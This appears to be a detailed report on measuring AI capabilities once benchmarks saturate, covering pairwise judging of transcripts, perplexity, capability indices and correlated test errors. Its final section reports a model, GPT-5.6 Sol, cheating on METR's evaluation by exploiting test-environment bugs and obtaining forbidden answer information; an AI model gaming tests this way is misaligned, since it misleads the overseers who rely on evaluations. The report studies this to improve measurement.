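The published solutions will also end up in training data. This had not yet affected any model that Epoch AI had tested by late October, as the latest known training cutoff was in June. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out the problems that were solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest. If it left out all 17 solved problems, only the 51 unsolved ones would remain. Every earlier model would score zero on those, so the test could show that a new model was better than the old ones but not by how much. To keep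 measuring progress, an evaluator would have to add new open problems regularly and run the current models on them before the solutions appear.

Solved problems whose solutions are unpublished can fill part of the gap between Tier 4 and the Erdős conjectures. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have already solved with short proofs. Every problem is therefore known to be solvable, and the people who solved it can say how hard it was. But these problems may be too easy for the best models. In the project's second round, at least one of the four AI systems received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. The project uses ordinary written proofs, so that round needed thirty expert referees to mark 39 submissions, and each added system requires new marking.

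## How to get new information from tests that models already pass

Two models that solve every item in a test get the same score, even if one reached the answers more directly, more cheaply or more consistently. Test software normally saves a transcript of each attempt, including the model's reasoning, messages and tool use, so evaluators often already have this information. Some tests include part of it in the score. ARC-AGI-3, for example, counts a model's actions. For most other tests, evaluators have to find out which differences between correct attempts reflect ability.

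### Predicting ability from correct answers

Researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several European institutes tried this in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). On a saturated test nobody knows how able the best models really are, so nobody can check a prediction. The researchers therefore simulated saturation with past models:

1. They took the models of one half-year as references, with known abilities, and the models of the next half-year as targets.
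2. They counted an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models had all solved it at the first attempt.
3. They gave each prediction method only transcripts in which a model had solved a saturated item.
4. They used item response theory on the remaining, harder items to measure each target's true ability, and compared it with the prediction.

The main experiment had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. All of them show their full reasoning, which most leading commercial models do not. The items came from existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, with at most 100 saturated items for each domain and half-year.

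The researchers compared four methods. One measures simple properties of a transcript, such as its length and the number of hedging words and tool calls. Another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. In absolute scoring, an AI judge rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two correct transcripts for the same item and predicts which one came from the more capable model. The researchers used the reference models, whose abilities are known, to convert each method's output into an ability estimate.

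The baseline for comparison uses scores alone. Since every answer it sees is correct, it can't tell the targets apart, and it gives each of them the average ability of the reference models. These are the average squared errors:

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores alone (baseline) | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Simple properties | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
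| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging had a squared error of 0.26, and the baseline's was 5.3 times as large. Its predictions are typically off by about half a unit of ability, which on the standard logistic curve is the difference between a 50% and a 62% chance of solving an item. The baseline is typically off by 1.17 units, or the difference between 50% and 76%.

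None of the other three methods significantly beat the baseline on the researchers' main statistical test, which also penalises confident errors. On squared error alone, embeddings and absolute scoring beat the baseline, though by much less than pairwise judging. When the researchers analysed each domain separately, even pairwise judging showed a significant gain on the main test only in coding and cybersecurity.

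Part of the 5.3-fold improvement is easy to get, because the baseline assumes that new models are no better on average than old ones. According to the researchers' overall ability estimates, the coding models of early 2026 were on average about one unit better than those of late 2025. Correctly guessing the new average and assigning it to all eight models would have given an error of about 0.11, the same as pairwise judging. The coding models of late 2025 differed more from each other, so the same kind of guess would have given an error of about 0.62, compared with 0.17 for pairwise judging. The comparison is rough, since the overall estimates include the easier items, but it suggests that pairwise judging did distinguish between the models of late 2025 and may have added little in early 2026.

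### From preferences to an ability estimate

One science item is to find the possible energies of a simple quantum system. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b stated the standard result in 722 characters, while the much more capable GLM-5.2 also proved it, using 2,141. The pairwise judge chose GLM-5.2 both before and after the researchers swapped the order of the transcripts. The absolute judge gave both models 6 out of 10.

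GLM-5.2's proof contains a mistake that the judge missed. The judge rewarded the presence of a derivation, and a developer could train a model to write derivations without making it more capable. But the simple properties, which include length, predicted ability much less well than the method did, so length alone doesn't explain the method's success.

To turn such preferences into a number, the evaluator first needs to know how sensitive the judge is. Suppose reference model A has an ability of 0 and reference model B an ability of 1. The judge compares them on 20 items, in both orders, and prefers B in 28 of the 40 comparisons. The researchers' formula adds 1 to each count, so that a unanimous verdict doesn't produce an infinite estimate:

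log-odds = ln((28 + 1) / (12 + 1)) = 0.80

One unit of ability therefore corresponds to 0.80 in log-odds. If the judge prefers a new model to B in 30 of 40 comparisons, the log-odds are ln(31 / 11) = 1.04, which puts the new model 1.04 / 0.80 = 1.3 units above B, at an ability of 2.3. If the judge prefers it to A in 34 of 40, the same calculation puts it 2.0 units above A, at an ability of 2.0. The two estimates average about 2.15. The full procedure gives more weight to benchmarks on which the judge is more reliable and pulls the result somewhat towards the average of the reference models.

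The judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, compared with $2 to $7 for absolute scoring. In coding and cybersecurity, judging a tenth of the items, for about $6, was enough to beat the baseline. Human baselines for the 50 new long tasks in the earlier example would cost $480,000, though they would also measure how long the tasks take people, which transcripts can't show.

### Which parts of a transcript matter

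The researchers removed one kind of content at a time and repeated the pairwise judging on a smaller sample of items. A dash means the items involved no tools.

| Domain | Error with the complete transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | – |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | – |

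Removing the reasoning made predictions three to four times worse in coding, cybersecurity and science. Predictions also got worse in mathematics, but that could be due to chance. Removing tool use made predictions worse in cybersecurity but not in coding, although it makes up about half of the transcripts in both. Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any field.

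Long transcripts are expensive to judge, but part of one is often enough. In coding, any third of the transcript beat the baseline by itself. In cybersecurity, only the last third did, so an evaluator who has to shorten those transcripts should keep the end.

### Where pairwise judging fails

For science and mathematics, the researchers were able to repeat the experiment on five half-years, starting in early 2024. Pairwise judging did no better than the baseline in four of the ten cases (science in late 2024, and mathematics in early 2024, early 2025 and early 2026). The problem persists in the most recent of these, where the error was 0.57, against 0.41 for the baseline.

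The worst failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models in the sample, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the squared error was 0.24 for the three non-reasoning target models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The judge's estimates for the reasoning models were 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. An underestimate of 2.5 units would make a model that solves 92% of certain problems appear to solve only half of them.

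The unfamiliar reasoning text explains at most part of this. When the researchers hid it, the error fell to 3.37, but that drop could be due to chance, and the estimates were still far too low. The judge and all the reference models were older, so the calibration contained no example of a correct answer from a reasoning model. An evaluator who relied on this method would have missed a jump in ability. Recalibrating on hard items with known answers whenever a new kind of model appears is a sensible precaution.

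Judging more items doesn't fix such errors. If the judge has a consistent bias, more comparisons only make the wrong estimate more stable, and for the mathematics models of early 2026 the error grew as the researchers added items. Older reference models also increase the error. For the science models of early 2026, it was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023. However, the error did not grow as targets moved further above the strongest reference model, which is encouraging for a method meant to work above the ceiling.

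The definition of saturation was also generous, because an item counted as saturated once three models had solved it, even if weaker models still failed. When the researchers instead required every reference and target model to solve an item, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. It stayed low in coding (0.19) and cybersecurity (0.40), but was 0.81 in mathematics and 1.18 in science, where the method was worse than guessing the average. Short answers to an easy science question leave little room for models to differ, whereas two successful attempts at a long coding task can differ greatly.

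### Closed models with hidden reasoning

The models that evaluators most want to measure usually come from companies that hide their models' reasoning. The researchers therefore tested the method on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using coding tasks with the reasoning removed from every transcript. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, and no other method did significantly better than the baseline.

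That result is promising, but it comes from a weak test. To beat the baseline, a prediction only has to be closer to the truth than the average of older reference models, and leading closed models are likely to be well above that average. The result doesn't show that the method could distinguish Fable 5 from GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the removal experiment, the error without reasoning was 0.75 in cybersecurity, still well below the baseline's 1.39, but 0.94 in science, above the baseline's 0.65. Hidden reasoning therefore leaves the method usable for coding and, with less precision, for cybersecurity, but not for science questions. Coding transcripts might fill that gap. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* reports that complete transcripts from coding and cybersecurity predicted ability in science and mathematics about as well as science and mathematics transcripts did. Nobody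 has yet shown that this also works with the reasoning removed. A developer can avoid the problem by applying the method to its own models, and an outside evaluator can ask for access to the reasoning.

### Requiring a higher success rate

Evaluators can also use old tasks to measure stronger models by requiring a higher success rate. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. A suite whose tasks are too short to measure such a model's 50% horizon may still have plenty of tasks near its 80% horizon.

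With a slope of b per doubling of task length, the 50% and 80% horizons are ln 4 / b doublings apart. For Opus 4.5, the distance is 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months and the slope stays the same, the 80% horizon will take about 14 months to reach the current 50% horizon, so the suite will stay useful for that much longer. For the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, the gain would be eight to ten months.

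The stricter bar requires more tasks for the same precision, because a task that a model has an 80% chance of passing provides less information than one it has a 50% chance of passing. If the slope is known, an evaluator needs about 1.6 times as many tasks near the 80% point, and about 25 times as many near a 99% point. This is part of why METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. With a slope of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of under four minutes.

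Faulty items do more damage at a higher bar too. Suppose 5% of the tasks at every length are impossible because of errors, the slope is 0.6, and the evaluator takes the horizon to be the length at which the observed success rate crosses the bar:

| Required success rate | Success rate needed on the sound tasks | Effect on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.6% | 11% too short |
| 80% | 84.2% | 28% too short |
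| 99% | 104% | no horizon exists |

Even a perfect model can't reach a 99% success rate, since it solves only 95% of the tasks. An evaluator who wants to require a higher success rate should therefore audit the short, easy tasks first, including those that models fail only occasionally. Even after this audit, the 80% horizon depends more on the choice of curve than the 50% horizon does, as METR's reanalysis of Opus 4.6 showed. But METR has found very similar growth at both levels, so the 80% horizon is a reasonable way to track the pace of progress once the 50% horizon becomes unreliable.

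For a test without task lengths, an evaluator can require a model to solve each item several times. Suppose one model solves every item 95% of the time and another 99% of the time. On 100 items with six attempts each, their average scores differ by 4 points. If an item counts only when all six attempts succeed, the models score about 73.5% and 94.1%, a gap of 20.6 points. The wider gap is easier to see but is no stronger as evidence, because both gaps come from the same 600 attempts per model and both are about four standard errors. The extra information comes from making six attempts instead of one, and the plain average captures it just as well.

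### Comparing models by how well they predict text

Before a language model learns to answer questions or use tools, its developer trains it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their base models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen.

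Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to the fourth. Doing this for every token, taking the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averaging the results gives the log-perplexity, also known as the loss:

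log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 = 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to that number, here 2.15. Lower values are better.

This measure has no practical ceiling because there is no pass mark. A model that raises the probability of a correct token from 90% to 95% improves its result, even though its best guess was already right. Real text is never fully predictable, so no model can get below some limit above zero, but nobody knows what that limit is. A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.76 has covered a fifth of the remaining distance if the limit is 0.60, and two fifths if it is 0.70. Near the limit, a small improvement could correspond to a large gain in ability, as OpenAI points out.

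OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 released models and one unreleased model on code from its internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further major new capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Raw benchmark scores near their maximum could not have shown this acceleration.

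The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In the later stage of reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for solving problems, which can make it far more capable without changing the base model's perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to OpenAI on behalf of Anthropic and published the loss curve of Anthropic's own models. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives figures from this reply, with scores from Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many benchmarks:

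| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same perplexity, although o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the best perplexity of the four but ranks below o1 and o3 on the index. An agreement among developers not to go below 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and permitted o3. Pachocki acknowledges this gap between perplexity and capability and proposes limits that combine perplexity with other measurements.

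Comparisons between companies also depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose model A splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and model B splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.90. A has the lower loss per token, but its total loss over the passage is 200 and B's is 180, so B predicted the text better. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes removes this distortion. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, reports that Microsoft has suggested using bits per byte for future comparisons. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's data and is directly comparable, because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to the text. Mowshowitz also passes on a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

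Choosing different text could also change the ranking. A model trained on more code will predict a codebase better, whether or not it is better at anything else. OpenAI made a similar point about GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their general abilities.

Another weakness is the small amount of text. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. If the losses on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1.5, the mean loss over 10,000 independent tokens would have a standard error of 0.015, or about eight months of progress at the rate before 2026. Comparing models on the same text reduces this error, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall in loss as steep as the recent one. Bias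 could explain more of it, for instance if newer models had trained on code that resembles the test set. Repeating the measurement on other held-out text would show whether the acceleration is general.

Developers can also easily inflate a model's perplexity to stay within a limit on it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. If such a model gave a probability of one in 20,000 to 1% of the tokens in the test, its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, for example from 0.76 to 0.86, with hardly any loss of useful ability. They still think a perplexity limit, as one component among several, is better than none.

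For an evaluator with no limit to enforce, perplexity is most useful for tracking one developer's base models over time, using the same text and tokenizer throughout. It can show that a new base model is better than the last even when both would pass every available test, but not what the new model can do. Pachocki writes that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which perplexity value.

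## How to join overlapping tests on one scale

Evaluators can use perplexity to compare base models, but most decisions concern finished models. The largest body of evidence on finished models is the results that developers and evaluators have already published on ordinary tests. No single test covers the whole range of ability, but many tests together can if some models have taken more than one of them. For example, if several models took both an easy mathematics test and a hard one, an evaluator can use their scores to work out how much harder the second test is. The evaluator can then compare a new model that solves everything on the easy test with an old model that solves nothing on the hard one.

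Overlapping tests also help expose faults. When two tests should measure the same ability but a model does much better on one, at least one of the tests should be checked. For example, Astra did far worse on the version of ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities than on the original. If the newer version is simply harder, a model trained before either set became public should also score lower on it.

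### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. The formula is the logistic curve of item response theory, with a whole benchmark in the place of a single item:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

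C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is shallower when the benchmark's items vary more in difficulty.

Two benchmarks of equal difficulty can reach their ceilings at quite different levels of model capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points. With these values, a model with an ECI of 160 would score about 76% on WeirdML and 96% on ARC-AGI.

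### How an error travels up the scale

Take two tests with a slope of 1, an easy one with a difficulty of 0 and a hard one whose difficulty nobody knows yet. With a slope of 1, the formula rearranges to

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score))

Model Y scores 95% on the easy test, so its capability is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94. It scores 25.7% on the hard test, so its capability is 1.06 units below that test's difficulty. The hard test's difficulty is therefore 2.94 + 1.06 = 4.0. Model Z took only the hard test and scored 73%, so its capability is 0.99 units above that difficulty, or about 5.0.

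Now suppose that the easy test's marking program rejected a few correct answers and that Y should have scored 97%. Y's capability would be 3.5, the hard test would be at 4.5, and Z would come out at about 5.5. Psychometricians call this linking error. It grows quickly as the score on the easy test approaches the ceiling:

| Y's score on the easy test | Y's capability | Difficulty of the hard test | Z's capability |
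|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 97% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

Z's estimate moves by half a unit when Y's easy score moves by two points, even though Z never took the easy test. The gap between Y and Z stays the same in every row because both took the hard test. A linking error therefore doesn't change rankings among the top models, but it distorts comparisons between new models and those that took only the easy test. People use these comparisons to measure progress over several years.

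Adding a test of medium difficulty would make the link more reliable. Suppose a weaker model, X, scores 73% on the easy test and 27% on a medium one, and Y scores 72% on the medium test and 25.7% on the hard one. Z again comes out at about 5.0, but a two-point error in any one of these scores moves it by only about 0.1. Random error falls much less, because each extra link adds some of its own. If every test has 200 independent items, Z's standard error falls from 0.40 to 0.36.

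Using several models for each link reduces random error further, but it doesn't correct a faulty test. If the marking program rejects correct answers, all the linking models score too low.

A wrong slope can cause as large an error as a wrong score. If the hard test's slope were 0.8 instead of 1, Z would again come out at 5.5. The gap between Y and Z would also be wrong, growing from 2.1 units to 2.6.

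### Fitting all the results together

Ho and colleagues fitted all the tests at once instead of working from one to the next. Their program started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusted all these numbers together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The calculation takes a few seconds. The program estimated 253 numbers from 1,324 scores, or roughly five scores for each number. Those scores covered about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

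A joint fit reduces the effect of any one score near the ceiling. Moving Y's capability from 2.9 to 3.5 changes its predicted score on the easy test by only two points, so if Y's mid-range scores on other tests point to 2.9, the fitted value will stay near 2.9 despite the small misfit on the easy test. The half-unit error in the example can occur when the tests are joined by only one link.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, specifies the medium setting of GPT-5.

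The ECI fixes the scores of these two models, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to them. If new results showed that the gap between the two was 5% wider, it would still be 20 points on the ECI. A model 20 points above GPT-5 would drop to about 19 points above it, even though that model had not changed.

One shared model is enough to place two groups of benchmarks relative to each other on the scale. Without one, either group could shift up or down as a whole without affecting the fit. To find a new benchmark's slope as well as its difficulty, an evaluator needs at least two models of different, known capability, and a third to check that the curve fits. Ho and colleagues left out every model with three or fewer benchmark results, and report that changing this cut-off hardly affected their findings.

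Epoch AI's current version estimates a range of plausible values for each number instead of a single best one. It assumes that scores scatter around the predicted score μ with

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

where σ is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. If σ is 10 points, the value on which Epoch AI centres its assumptions, a score near 95% is typically off by 4.4 points. That is a smaller error in points but a larger one in capability. With a slope of 1, 10 points at the middle of the curve correspond to about 0.4 units, and 4.4 points at 95% correspond to about 0.9. The fit therefore gives less weight to scores near the ceiling. Epoch AI also treats a perfect score as 99.9%, since a true 100% would imply infinite capability.

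### The index near its own ceiling

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues found a rise of 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67) on their own scale, which is very roughly 13 to 16 ECI points. This estimate and Epoch AI's 14 points draw on much of the same data, so their agreement mostly shows that the change of method made little difference.

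Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration in October 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures show an acceleration: the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon and an index made from several mathematics benchmarks. METR's horizon is the more useful confirmation of the ECI's result because it comes from a separate set of tasks, whereas the mathematics index probably shares tests with the ECI.

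Estimates for single models are less certain. OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. At 14 points a year, that interval spans nearly three months of progress. In an earlier edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, or about six months of progress. That interval extends almost twice as far above the score as below it, much like METR's intervals for its strongest models.

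Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that an ECI score, like an Elo score in chess, has no maximum. But the index can still fail to score a very capable model. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, and a model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on 38 of the 41 would therefore get no ECI. Epoch AI uses all of a qualifying model's scores, but those near 0% and 100% add little, so the newest model's position may depend mostly on as few as four benchmarks.

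Leaving out one benchmark at a time shows how much such an estimate depends on any single benchmark. Suppose a model's four informative scores individually imply an ECI of 158, 160, 162 and 172, and all have equal weight. The average is 163. It drops to 160 without the last benchmark and rises to 165 without the first. At 14 points a year, those two averages are four months apart. An evaluator who publishes an index should give this range next to the score and name the benchmark that changes the score most.

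Most models score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks, where a small difference in score stands for a large difference in capability. With a slope of 1, a test looks 0.7 units harder if a model scores 2% on it rather than 4%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason. If so, the first models to do well on such a benchmark may be rated too highly until more models score in the middle range.

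Epoch AI refits the whole index each time results arrive, and its *FAQ* warns that a model's score can shift slightly even if its own results haven't changed. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore take both scores from the same edition. Indices built by different organisations can differ by more. For example, o3 leads o1 by 4.4 points in Epoch AI's index and by 6.5 points in Anthropic's internal version. *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, describes the internal version as only sparsely linked to the public data.

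A commenter on the launch post suggested extending the index back before 2023 with benchmarks that models have already saturated, to show that the method can still work once today's benchmarks are saturated too. An evaluator could use the same data to test this directly, by fitting the index as it would have stood two years ago, without the harder benchmarks that came later, then adding those benchmarks and seeing how far the leading models' scores move. If they moved by ten points, the scores of today's leading models could be off by as much.

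Ho and colleagues hoped that their method could also give early warning if AI began to speed up its own development. Epoch AI reports that, in simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. A real acceleration would be harder to detect, because models would also reach the ceilings of the remaining benchmarks sooner.

METR has its own index, MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to their November update. Converting points on one index to points on another requires scores for the same models on both. Suppose that two models score 130 and 150 on the ECI and 10 and 14 on a second index. One point on the second index then corresponds to five ECI points over that range, and scores from more shared models would show whether the relation is linear. A second index is most useful as a check if it draws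 on different tests, as METR's time horizons do, because two indices that use the same benchmarks will share errors.

### One ability or several

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. Some of its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues read this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

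In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested the assumption of a single ability on scores for 12 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had published by 6 July 2026. Four of the benchmarks, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. The main tests use the 96 model configurations, out of 421, that had a score on every benchmark (one model at different reasoning settings counts as several configurations). Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

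Models that do well on one of the 12 benchmarks tend to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. Factor analysis, which finds a few underlying dimensions that explain many correlated scores, gave one dominant dimension that accounts for 79% of the total variation.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, which alone could make all the scores rise together. Zhu therefore removed the part of each score that release date predicts and repeated the analysis. The economic benchmarks still did not form a separate dimension. When Zhu forced the analysis to extract three dimensions, the four economic benchmarks did group together, but none of the usual criteria supported extracting more than one.

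The second test was whether using more than one dimension improves prediction. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11, first using their plain average and then using three dimensions estimated without the hidden benchmark. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three dimensions explained 81%. The squared error fell by about a sixth, and the 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero. The gain was similar for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to economic tasks.

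The tests disagree partly because the first is much harder to pass. The total variance of 12 standardised benchmarks is 12, and the first dimension accounted for 9.53, leaving 2.47 for all the others. To count as real, a second dimension had to exceed 1.57, a level that random data rarely reach. That is 64% of the remaining variance, and the second dimension accounted for only 0.91. A second ability could therefore be real and still fail this test. The prediction test is more sensitive because even a minor dimension can slightly reduce the error on many models.

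The predictive result has weaknesses too. It holds for linear methods but reverses for decision-tree methods, although those predicted less well overall. The 11 remaining benchmarks always included the three other economic ones, so similar tests may have predicted one another. Zhu also compared the three dimensions with a plain average, and an index that gives more weight to informative benchmarks, as the ECI does, might narrow the gap.

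One number seems good enough for tracking progress over several years, because most of the difference between an old model and a new one lies along the main dimension. The smaller dimensions matter more when choosing between two models released in the same month or making a decision about one dangerous skill. Epoch AI therefore also publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. But Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks for such an index, so one saturated test can remove half of the evidence.

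The assumption also becomes riskier near the ceiling, because benchmarks in different subjects don't saturate at the same time. Suppose a model is at 165 in mathematics and 155 in everything else, and half of its informative benchmarks are mathematical. Its index is about 160. If models saturate enough of the other tests that mathematics makes up three quarters of the informative ones, the same model's index rises to 162.5, which would look like two months of progress.

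### When ten tests are worth two

Ten benchmarks that all give the same answer are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. The correction for related tasks in METR's suite applies to whole tests too. If the errors of any two of k equally precise tests have a correlation of r, the k tests are worth this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | Ten tests are worth | A hundred tests are worth |
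|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The correlation in this formula is between the errors in a model's scores, which are a problem when they push several scores in the same direction at once. The 0.79 correlation that Zhu found is between the benchmark scores themselves. Those correlate mainly because some models are better than others, and an index depends on that.

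A shared format is one cause. If ten tests are all multiple choice, a model that is good at ruling out implausible options gains on all ten. Tests from the same makers can also share errors. One review process let faults through in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath's four tiers, so a model's results on two tiers aren't fully independent evidence. Another cause is selective reporting, since a developer may publish only the results that make its model look good. Epoch AI reduces this risk by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad.

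Training exposure is harder to deal with. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both take their tasks from the history of software projects, and models have had access to some of the solutions to both. A developer that trains heavily on competition mathematics will raise its model's scores on every test of that type, even if the model gets no better at other mathematics.

Epoch AI's formula has no term for errors that benchmarks share, so its intervals don't account for them. If a model's position is estimated from four benchmarks whose errors correlate at 0.5, the four give only as much information as 1.6 independent benchmarks, and the interval should be nearly 60% wider than the formula gives.

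An evaluator can look for errors that benchmarks share by comparing models' actual scores with their predicted ones. If the models that score higher than predicted on one benchmark also tend to do so on another, the two tests have something in common beyond general capability. It may be a real skill, such as coding, or a flaw that both tests share. A test of the same skill in a different format and from a different source can help the evaluator tell which.

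This check can't detect an error that affects every test in the index. If a developer's training raised a model's scores on all 41 benchmarks equally, the fit would give the model a higher capability estimate, and the predictions would still match the scores well. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers. If that raises all their models' scores equally, the ECI understates how far behind those models are, and only tests from outside the index could reveal this.

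## How test conditions distort the highest scores

Near the top of a test's range, a decision about a single task, such as whether to accept a doubtful solution, can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. In the earlier example of 20 one-hour tasks with a slope of 0.5, solving 19 tasks instead of 18 raised the estimate from 21 hours to 59. For a model in the middle of the range, solving 11 instead of 10 would raise it only from 60 minutes to 79.

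### When a model cheats

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1 in June, it detected more cheating than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In some tasks, for example, the model obtained information about the answer that it was not supposed to have.

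| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Left out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| As successes | over 270 h | – |

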